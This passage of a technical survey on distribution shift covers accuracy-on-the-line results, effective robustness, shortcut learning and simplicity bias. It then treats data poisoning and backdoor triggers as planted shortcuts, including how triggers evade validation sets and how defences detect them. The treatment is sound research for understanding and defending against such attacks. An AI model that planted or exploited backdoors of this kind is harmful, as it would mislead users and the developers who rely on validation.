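| Wheat heads in photographs | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Experimental batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Code completion | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

These figures show how much a shift can lower performance, but not the typical drop, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They also examined real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as recognising objects from a car in new locations, and left them out.

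A drop in accuracy does not always mean that the shift itself did the damage. Wheat heads are harder to find where the plants grow close together, so a model may do worse in a new region even if it trained there. Let g be a model whose training data included examples from Q. The shift gap then has two parts:

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = [R_Q(f) − R_Q(g)] + [R_Q(g) − R_P(f)]

The first bracket is the performance lost by training on the wrong distribution, and the second is the difference in difficulty. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues measured the first bracket directly by training with and without deployment data in the training set and testing on deployment data both times. They did this for the wheat, satellite and cell images, so those gaps are not due to harder test images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop on their new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets to slightly harder images,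 which puts at least some of that drop in the second bracket.

### Accuracy on the line

In Recht and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the new test sets rose steadily with accuracy on the old ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy, with both axes stretched near 0% and 100%, and the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on another replication of that dataset, and for 98.4% on satellite images.

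Nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern deep networks. Changing the amount of regularisation, the length of training or the number of training images moved a model along the line but not off it. Ben-David's bound does not predict this. Bounds of that kind limit how far the two accuracies can differ, so one can be predicted precisely from the other only when they are nearly equal, whereas Miller and colleagues found accuracies that differed substantially but predictably.

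They offer a simple model of how this can happen. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and the centres of the clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the spread of the clouds by γ, and moves the centres somewhat in a random direction. A linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction is almost perpendicular to it when there are many dimensions, so the random movement hardly matters. What remains is

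Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P)

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, does the stretching. If α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on P gets about 81.5% on Q, and one with 99% gets about 94.8%. The argument fails if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the classifier, or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size.

The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy has exceptions. On the tissue slides in WILDS, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals were between 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate at a new one. For CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation. As the simple model predicts, it explained 93% when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024)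 show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises.

### Effective robustness

If a line exists, a more accurate model will usually do better under shift without being any more robust in a useful sense. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define effective robustness as a model's height above the line:

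ρ(f) = [accuracy of f on Q] − β(accuracy of f on P)

Here β is the accuracy on Q that the line predicts for an ordinary model. They compare one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. If the line has the slope of 0.7 used above, it predicts 72.2% for the first model and 81.5% for the second, so their effective robustness is +2.8 and −5.5 points. The second model is still slightly more accurate in deployment. Effective robustness measures whether a technique does something that ordinary improvements in accuracy don't, but it is a poor basis for choosing which model to use.

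Taori and colleagues also track relative robustness, the change in accuracy on Q when a technique is applied to a given model. The two measures can have opposite signs. On a test that scores models on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But adversarial training lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common image network, by an average of 8.5 points on the same test.

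Across 204 ImageNet models, most techniques for improving robustness gave no effective robustness to natural shifts, and robustness to artificial corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts. Even then, the best models scored only 1 to 2 points higher on new test sets than their original test accuracy predicted, and a network trained on 300 million images scored slightly lower than predicted.

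### Tests from 2026

Recent models still lose performance under shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models that make predictions from tables. These models have already trained on a huge number of other tables, and they take the labelled rows of a new table as part of their input, with no further training. The three tasks were predicting loan repayment, high levels of lead in children's blood, and whether people vote. (Two of the nine models needed too much memory for the voting data.)

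Loza and colleagues measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. They report drops of 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest on the lead data, where the shift was between levels of household poverty. They conclude that every model got worse, although they also mention a few small improvements. Models that did better in distribution tended to do better out of distribution, as with the image models.

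They classify the loan data as label shift, because the share of borrowers who repay differs between the two test sets. But ROC-AUC compares a random positive with a random negative, so it does not depend on how common each class is and would not change under pure label shift. Either the borrowers within each class also differ, or the drop in ROC-AUC is sampling error. Sampling error is quite possible for small drops, since the in-distribution test set has only 278 cases, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.03 if the classes are about equal in size.

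The losses are much larger for robots. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports on 17 robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On eight simulated tasks under normal conditions, they succeeded 63.8% to 98.5% of the time. When the experimenters altered the scene, camera, robot or instruction before the start, average success fell by 25 to 42 percentage points. Changes made while the robot was working, such as moving the target object, lowered it by 17 to 33 points. In preliminary tests, some policies still made the usual grasping movement after the object had been removed.

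Success under normal conditions was only a rough guide to robustness. The two weakest policies were also the weakest under both kinds of change, but the strong policies ranked differently when conditions changed. FastWAM and MolmoAct2 succeeded 97.8% and 97.2% of the time under normal conditions, but 55.9% and 71.2% when conditions changed before the start. The averages also hide large differences between individual disturbances. One disturbance to how commands are carried out reduced 12 of the 17 policies to below 1% success, while two others still succeeded more than 70% of the time. A single robustness score therefore depends heavily on which disturbances the benchmark includes.

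Lin and colleagues' OODBench tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on about 40,000 yes-or-no items. All ten models tested did notably worse on these items than on ordinary data. The items concern common objects that are incidental to the scene or look unusual. Lin and colleagues found these objects by using models that score how well an image matches a description and selecting objects with unexpectedly weak matches.

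Choosing items this way makes the result harder to interpret, because it selects for difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. Taori and colleagues saw the effect of such filtering in ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models. Lin and colleagues also offer separate evidence that their items are out of distribution, including negligible overlap in content with the training data of open models. Nobody outside the company that trained a closed model can check its training data for overlap.

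### Does broad pretraining help?

A model pretrained on much of the web may do well on an OOD test because it has learned something general, or because its pretraining data included images like those in the test. In the second case the test is no longer out of distribution. Miller and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell which explanation is right. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images were more accurate on both the original and shifted test sets, but the relationship between the two accuracies followed the same line as for networks trained from scratch. On photographs from wildlife cameras, pretrained networks followed a different line. They suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints may have prepared the networks for cameras in new positions, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above.

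They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning. Training on ImageNet should give a network no advantage on the original CIFAR-10 test set over a replication. The networks' accuracies on the two sets were closer than the usual line predicts, but still not equal. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 and the rest from harder images in the replication.

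The tabular models provide a partial check on overlap, because a model pretrained only on synthetic tables cannot have been trained on the real test tables. If pretraining on real tables made models more robust, or exposed them to the test data, those models should have smaller drops in performance. Loza and colleagues found a mean drop of about 0.019 for models pretrained on real tables and 0.012 for the synthetic group. The real-data group did better out of distribution only because its in-distribution performance was higher. This evidence is weak, since the paper counts one model, TabFM, in the real-data group but elsewhere describes its training data as synthetic.

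Users of a model may not need to know why it works in current conditions until those conditions change again. A model that relied on having seen similar examples may then fail where one that learned something general would not. To find out which of these explains a model's performance, researchers need to know what was in the pretraining data, or to remove the relevant examples and retrain.

For large language models, the term "out-of-distribution" is ambiguous. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that each stage of training has its own distribution, and that developers often don't disclose the pretraining data. A coding request in an unusual format may resemble text from pretraining but nothing in the fine-tuning data. If the model fails on it, the model has the relevant knowledge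 but doesn't follow the instruction, so more fine-tuning could help. Adapting the model to unlabelled user questions cannot help it answer a question about an event after training ended, because those questions don't contain the answer. The system has to look the answer up or decline to give one.

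## Shortcut features and why networks rely on them

How much a shift harms a model depends on which input features the model uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common the disease was there.

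A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. It differs from an irrelevant feature, which does not predict the label even in the training data, and from an imperfect cue, which is sometimes wrong but is equally reliable in training and deployment.

| Feature | Kind | Agrees with the label in training | Agrees in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction the animal faces | Irrelevant | 50% | 50% |
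| Shape, as the network reads it | Imperfect cue | 90% | 90% |
| Background (grass for cows, sand for camels) | Shortcut | 95% | 50% |

On the training distribution P, a classifier that uses only the background is 95% accurate, and one that uses only shape is 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, combining them doesn't help. They disagree on 14% of images, and in those cases the background classifier is right more often (9.5% of all images, against 4.5% for the shape classifier). The classifier with the lowest risk on P therefore always follows the background. In deployment its accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape classifier's stays at 90%.

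The training worked correctly here. More data from P would not change the result, and the background classifier would score higher on a held-out test from P. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on where people will use the model. Grass is a good cue for cows if every photograph will come from the same farms.

### When the true feature is perfect

It is harder to explain why a network uses a shortcut when it could do better without it. If all the chairs in a training set are red, redness is a sensible rule for recognising chairs. But if a few are not red and every chair has a back and legs, the exceptions should teach the network not to rely on redness, as Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021) argue in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*. Likewise, a network that recognised shapes perfectly would classify every cow and camel correctly without using the background.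 Yet networks often use the background in tasks like this.

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why models rely on shortcuts. Earlier explanations assumed that the true feature was noisy or that the shortcut was easier to learn. The paper rules out both by studying tasks in which the true features separate the classes perfectly with a linear boundary, while the shortcut takes only two values and is wrong on some training examples. Linear classifiers can still rely on the shortcut, for a geometric reason and a statistical one.

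### The geometric mechanism

An example's margin is a linear classifier's score for it multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. The maximum-margin classifier has the weight vector with the smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If a linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually brings the weight vector's direction closer to that of the maximum-margin classifier.

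Networks need larger weights to fit more examples. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did not explain it, but they suspect that larger samples contain more rare, hard examples.

The majority are the images with the usual background, and the minority are the exceptions. Suppose that fitting the majority by shape alone takes weights of length 10, while fitting the much smaller minority takes only 2. A classifier that ignores the background then needs weights of length at least 10. The background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and its weight is w.

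The alternative is to set w = 1. The background alone then gives every majority image a margin of 1 and every minority image a margin of −1, so shape has to contribute 2 on the minority images, which takes shape weights of length 2 × 2 = 4. If those weights don't reduce the margin of any majority image, the total length is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, which is much less than 10.

The maximum-margin classifier's weight vector can have a length of at most 4.1. On majority images, the background contributes w to the margin, and shape has to supply the remaining 1 − w needed for a margin of 1. This requires a length of at least 10 × (1 − w), so w must be at least 0.59. When the background of a majority image with a margin of 1 switches, the margin falls by 2w, to about −0.18 or lower, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

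More generally, let r be the length needed to fit the minority by the true features divided by the length needed to fit everything. Leaving out some small terms, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

As the minority shrinks, r approaches 0 and w must be close to 1 or higher. If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the shortcut gets no weight.

The effect also occurs in tabular data. The same researchers took a table of personal habits and obesity levels and selected 591 people so that using public transport agreed with the label for all but 10. A maximum-margin classifier trained on these people was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the shortcut agreed with the label and 57.2% accurate where it did not. The classifier made no test errors when trained on the original data.

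### The statistical mechanism

Now suppose that the true feature equals the label y, and the shortcut equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The minority of examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label are as hard to fit as the majority, so the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, but gradient descent still uses it. At the start every example has the same loss, so the first step moves the weights in the direction of the average of label times features. That average is 1 for the true feature and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for the shortcut. With p = 0.95, the shortcut's weight grows 90% as much as the true feature's in that step.

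Later steps do little to correct this, because the gradient shrinks as the margins grow. For very small steps and the exponential loss e^(−margin), the weights after training time t are

shortcut weight = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1−p)t)]

true-feature weight = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) × (1 + 2(1−p)t)]

With p = 0.95 these give the following values.

| Training time t | Shortcut weight | True-feature weight | Ratio |
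|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 6.08 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.47 | 12.99 | 0.11 |

The shortcut's weight levels off at ½ ln[p/(1−p)] and never falls. Its relative influence declines only because the other weight keeps growing, in proportion to the logarithm of training time t. Halving the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the other weight, from 0.24 to 0.12, takes nearly 500 times as much training.

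In this small example the true feature always has the larger weight, so reversing the shortcut causes no errors by itself. Errors appear if the shortcut is much stronger in deployment than in training. At t = 1,000 it would have to be more than about four times as strong.

### Tests on deep networks

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same failures in ResNets. They drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images. The colour pattern matched the class in half of the training images. Accuracy fell by at least about 10 percentage points when the pattern no longer matched the class.

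In another CIFAR-10 design, every image had a line in one colour channel, and the line was unrelated to the image's class. Brightening the line at test time lowered accuracy by at least about 27 points. The channel also held a faint copy of the picture, which did help identify the class, so a network that used the channel was exposed to changes in the line. When the researchers removed the faint copy, brightening the line no longer lowered accuracy.

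Their remaining design used photographs of cats and dogs. Nearly all of the 18,000 training images were bluish, and about 20 were greenish. On all-greenish test images, accuracy fell by roughly 20 points or more, though the drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images were greenish. The colour did not predict the animal, but the difference between the colour channels did, and it changed sign in greenish images. A shortcut can therefore be hard for a person to spot.

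The researchers attribute these three drops to geometry. They isolated the statistical mechanism by pairing every image with both a matching and a mismatching version of the shortcut, then duplicating the images with matching shortcuts until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin solution, yet networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network trained without duplicates was not completely robust either, so deep networks probably have other reasons for using shortcuts.

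### Are large margins to blame?

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input predicted the label perfectly. Another, the shortcut, was ten times larger in scale and agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% in the test. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the exceptions using random noise in the other inputs. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so shortcut learning does not require an oversized model.

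They propose changing the loss so that it rises again once a margin passes some threshold, which pushes all margins towards the same value. In their linear task, a classifier with equal margins on every example can use only the true feature. Such losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, without anyone having to label the shortcut. (Developers who know which examples are exceptions can instead train for the worst-performing group.)

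Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that margins are not the only cause of shortcut reliance. They studied linear networks on data that form clusters, most of them organised by the shortcut. Networks learn the directions of the large clusters faster, and these directions keep more influence after training, even under a strong penalty on large margins. This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' result, because the true feature in Puli and colleagues' task has no spread, which makes equal margins achievable. When examples vary within each cluster, equal margins are generally not achievable, and the best compromise favours the larger clusters. Controlling margins is therefore a promising but incomplete remedy.

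### Simplicity bias

Neither of Nagarajan and colleagues' mechanisms requires the shortcut to be simpler than the true feature. A related claim is that training favours simple features, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) counts a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it.

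In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the images had no effect on the networks' outputs, although a network trained on the vehicles alone was 95.4% accurate.

The digits were also the better predictor, so relying on them might simply have been reasonable. Shah and colleagues therefore built synthetic data with one simple feature that predicted the label with 95% accuracy and several complex features that each predicted it with 100% accuracy. Small networks given only the complex features learned them perfectly. When the simple feature was present, the networks did not use the complex ones and got about 95% on new data. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even without distribution shift. Neither adversarial training nor combining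 several networks removed this bias.

These datasets were designed to reveal the bias, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it explains failures on natural data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) notes that "feature" has no rigorous general definition. The bias also depends on the architecture. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing the activation function, the non-linear operation that each unit applies, steered networks towards either half of images paired in a similar way.

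It may be better to ask how easily a network can extract a feature than how simple the feature is. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this availability and finds that it can outweigh how well the feature predicts the label. Lim and colleagues made a patch in the corner of digit images more available just by enlarging it. (A backdoor trigger is much like such a patch, a shortcut that an attacker plants.)

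### Does more data help?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. With N examples, a rule costs

[bits to describe the rule] + N × [extra bits per label because the rule predicts imperfectly]

Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 extra bits per label, while the shape rule takes 1,000 and 0.1. The background rule needs fewer bits in total up to N = 2,250 labels, and the shape rule needs fewer after that. Suppose a third rule also works out where each photograph came from and uses local regularities. If it takes 10,000 bits and no extra bits per label, it needs the fewest bits beyond N = 90,000, but it may fail in a new place. More data would therefore make the model more robust at first and then less robust.

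Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on altered handwritten digits switched between features as this account predicts. The account still does not cover the original cow example, where the background is a better predictor than shape on P. In that case, no amount of data from P would lead a network to rely on shape alone.

### Language and vision-language models

Large models trained on varied data also use shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on correlations between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. It did not test reasoning models, and its findings for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because those models' training data are not public. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that did arithmetic as if the order of operations never mattered. This worked on questions that followed a fixed template,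 but performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models of the time often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns that were absent from the fine-tuning data, but lowered overall performance. One would expect this from the cow example, where a model that ignores the background loses 5 points wherever the usual correlation still holds. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that overall benchmark scores often hide whether an answer came from the object or its surroundings.

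Shortcuts may also make errors harder to catch. According to *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), they undermine methods for detecting hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Some of these methods look for low confidence or inconsistent answers, but a model that follows a shortcut can be confident and consistent when it is wrong.

Some recent work uses "shortcut" to mean a way around a particular problem, rather than a feature that happened to match the labels in training. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined frontier models on difficult science problems and judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct came from invalid methods. A model that uses such shortcuts may still fail on problems where they don't work, and a benchmark that checks only final answers would not reveal this risk.

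## Is poisoning a form of distribution shift?

A patch in the corner of an image can mislead a network whether an attacker or a careless photographer put it there. Some researchers therefore treat poisoning as a kind of distribution shift. They argue that a poisoned model, like a model under shift, learns from one distribution and is then used on another. They also argue that a backdoor trigger is a planted shortcut feature, and that networks learn planted shortcuts for the same reasons as accidental ones. Each of these arguments applies to some attacks but not all.

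### The case for one problem

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, make the argument formally for backdoors. In the poisoned data, every example with the trigger has the attacker's chosen label:

P′(label = attacker's choice | trigger present) = 1

In deployment, the trigger has no bearing on the true label, so with ten equally common classes, an input containing the trigger has a 10% probability of belonging to the target class. In the cow and camel example, the background agreed with the label 95% of the time in training and 50% in deployment. The trigger's agreement with the label shifts in the same way, but the numbers are more extreme.

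*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes triggers in much the same way. The comparison also has practical uses. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) adapts a method for removing shortcuts from language models. It trains a second model alongside the main one to learn the link between trigger and label, so that the main model learns the actual task. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) filters out training texts whose words or grammar predict a label suspiciously well. Liu and colleagues expect more methods to carry over in both directions, but found only a few studies that had tried this.

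Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor. Planted features can generalise, as natural ones do. In *Lilith* (2026), a backdoor trained with a single trigger also responded to a family of other triggers absent from the victim's training data.

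Poisoning and distribution shift can each harm the same learning process. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) analyses a model that learns to solve a problem through written intermediate steps, where the answer depends on k relevant bits of the input. Training fails when a fraction 1/(2(k−1)) of the steps (5% for k = 11) have wrong values. It also fails with no wrong values if the relevant bits always equal one another in the training inputs.

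### Where the comparison fails

Liu and colleagues' definition covers only backdoors planted through data. A targeted attack, such as Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, needs no trigger. Its target is an ordinary photograph, so the deployment distribution can be exactly P. An attacker who edits a model's weights does not change the training distribution, so the model can fail even when the training and deployment distributions are clean and identical.

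The learning problem can differ too. A network that has to tell cows from camels can fit the training images by shape or by background. A dirty-label backdoor leaves much less choice, because only the sticker explains why a stop sign is labelled "speed limit". The network must either use the sticker or memorise each image. In a clean-label attack, the rest of the picture also explains the label, so the network can ignore the trigger. This may be why clean-label backdoors are harder to plant.

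The largest difference between poisoning and natural shift is that an attacker looks for weaknesses. An attacker can test many triggers on a similar network, keep the best one and decide when to use it, whereas a hospital does not choose its scanner to defeat a classifier. But an attacker usually controls a small fraction of the training data, while a natural shift can replace every input with something absent from that data.

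The two failures also leave evidence in different places. Staff at a new hospital can collect slides, compare them with the training set and label a few hundred, but they can't collect triggered inputs until the attacker uses some. A validation set from P contains practically no triggered inputs. One split off from the poisoned data contains them with the attacker's label, so backdoored answers are scored as correct. But a developer with poisoned data already has examples of the trigger, if they can find them, whereas a developer preparing for a shift may have no examples from Q.

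### Telling triggers from natural features

Finding the trigger may be impossible without some assumption about it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing any labels. Networks trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" when a test image contained a hat. Khaddaj and colleagues also found a trigger without poisoning the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball". They cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

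"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" (Khaddaj et al., 2023) concludes that triggers are indistinguishable from natural features unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. The paper argues from examples and does not prove this as a theorem, but the conclusion seems right. Whether a hat on a cat in a training image is poison depends on who put it there and why, which the pixels and labels do not record.

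Every defence therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's activations, and others assume that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one more training example with it greatly changes the model's output on other examples with it.

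To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack. They then removed the most suspicious tenth of the training set (a fifth in one case) and retrained. Across eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images ranged from 10.7% to 75.6% before the removal and from 83.1% to 85.1% after it. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier defence, which assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better against six of the attacks but reached only 71.3% against one clean-label attack.

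A natural feature can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where one more photograph can greatly improve a model's accuracy on that breed. A filter based on strength might therefore remove the examples a model needs when the breed becomes more common in deployment, so a defence against poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to distribution shift.

### What a small poison rate guarantees

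Moving from P′ to P is itself a small distribution shift. A trained model's error rates on the two differ by at most ε, so a large test set can measure the damage to clean accuracy to within about ε, even if it is split off from the contaminated data. Ordinary shift has no such guarantee, because nothing limits the distance between P and Q.

The guarantee concerns an average, however. Let T be a group of inputs that makes up a share q of P. Errors on T contribute q × [error on T] to the total, so

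error on T ≤ R_P(f) / q

If the total error is 5%, the error on a group that makes up half of all inputs is at most 10%. For a group that makes up 5% or less, the bound is 100% or more, so the total error places no limit on the group's error. Triggered inputs may make up almost none of the inputs. The bound is just as uninformative for a rare group of patients, which is why subpopulation shift can also surprise developers.

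Suppose a backdoored model has 5% error on ordinary inputs and 95% error on triggered ones. If a share q of deployment inputs carries the trigger, the model's total error is (1−q) × 5% + q × 95%.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Total error |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.09% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 100% | 95% |

At 0.1%, the increase is too small to notice in most tests. The attacker may not care about the total, because someone who wants to get one bag past a luggage scanner needs the trigger only on that bag.

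### Label noise can reverse the usual relationship

Models that are more accurate in distribution are usually more accurate out of distribution too. Sanyal and colleagues found that contaminated labels can reverse this relationship. Their study is therefore the most direct evidence of how poisoning and distribution shift interact.

Their first experiment used handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was below 5. The researchers flipped some labels at random and coloured the digits so that colour was linked to the label, more strongly in training than in the out-of-distribution test. They then trained three-layer networks of various widths until they made no training errors. When few labels were wrong, the networks that did better in distribution also did better out of distribution, but at higher noise rates they did worse out of distribution.

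The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site, such as military facilities. In 90% of the training images, the kind of site matched a particular region, so networks could use the region as a shortcut for identifying the site. Sanyal and colleagues added label noise with a probability of 0.5. They fine-tuned about 400 networks (the main text says more than 400 and the appendix nearly 400), varying the architecture, width, learning rate and penalty on large weights, and tested them on images from a later period.

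Among networks that fitted the noisy labels exactly, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The two rose together among networks that fitted clean labels exactly and, less closely, among networks that trained on noisy labels without fitting them all. When the researchers removed the shortcut, the link between region and label, but kept the noise, the two accuracies were almost unrelated. The reversal therefore needed a shortcut, wrong labels and a network that had fitted them exactly.

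The evidence on exact fitting is a little weaker than the rest. The networks that did not fit every label had stopped training earlier, were narrower or had stronger regularisation, and any of these differences could itself have affected the results. The noise was also random and very heavy, so the experiment shows what contamination does to a model under shift, but not what a skilled attacker could achieve.

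### The three conditions

Sanyal and colleagues prove a related theorem for linear classifiers. It divides the features into signal features, which determine the label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features. Suppose the classifier gives weight to m of them. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each of these m weights has a size between τ and M.
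- On average, the shift works against the classifier, lowering its score by at least γ per unit of total nuisance weight.
- No positive score is larger than τγm, so the average effect of the shift is enough to cancel it.

Let C be the largest positive score, and let σ measure how much the shift varies at random in each feature. The shift then reverses any given positive prediction with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

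Γ = m × (τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

For example, suppose every nuisance weight has size 0.1, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1. The lower bound on the probability of a reversal is zero when m = 20, 71% when m = 40 and 99.97% when m = 100. It rises because the average effects of the shift add up across features, while the random variations partly cancel.

This explains how more data can lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The signal features can't account for a wrong label, so a classifier that fits the wrong label has to use nuisance features. At a noise rate of 20%, 300 examples contain about 60 wrong labels and 3,000 contain about 600. As the dataset grows, the classifier uses more nuisance features and gives them more weight. It also learns the signal better, so its in-distribution accuracy improves. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, larger noisy datasets raised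 in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, while larger clean datasets raised both.

The second condition is the most demanding. In the simulations, the researchers chose the shift after training and pointed it against the sign of each nuisance weight, as an attacker would. When they turned the shift until it was nearly perpendicular to the weights, the usual positive relationship returned. Sanyal and colleagues reply that exact perpendicularity is unlikely and that a slight misalignment is enough. But in a high-dimensional space, a shift unrelated to the classifier will be close to perpendicular, which is how Miller and colleagues explain the usual linear relationship. The satellite results show that natural shifts can sometimes meet the condition, perhaps because a shortcut gives many models the same weakness.

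### Label noise and adversarial examples

Fitting wrong labels can also make a model vulnerable to small changes to its inputs at test time. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label is always 0, and 10% of 1,000 training labels are wrong. A classifier that fits every training label must output 1 at about 100 points. The intervals where it outputs 1 can be so narrow that its test error is practically zero. Yet almost every input lies within 0.05 of one of those points, so an attacker who can move inputs by 0.05 can nearly always cause an error.

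Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a general version. Adversarial risk is the probability that some change of size at most ρ makes the classifier wrong. Let N_ρ be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all possible inputs, and let η be the rate of random label errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4 once the number of training examples reaches

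(8N_ρ/η) × log(2N_ρ/δ)

Earlier work assumed that the data fell into dense balls that each contained a single class, which may not be true of real images. The new theorem drops that assumption, but for the MNIST digits with ρ = 0.2 it requires more than 10^784 examples, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that this number can't be much lower without further assumptions. They suspect that the functions neural networks tend to learn make the problem worse.

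They also compare random errors with the worst possible choice of poisoned examples. With twice the radius ρ and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, random errors cause at least half as much adversarial risk as the worst-case poison. An attacker's skill therefore adds little to this kind of harm. It matters far more for a backdoor, because random errors do not train a network to respond to a chosen trigger.

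Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on clean labels, and more robust than networks trained on random errors at the same rate. People mostly mislabelled unusual images, which have few ordinary images near them.

### Training for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average training loss with the worst risk over a set U of distributions:

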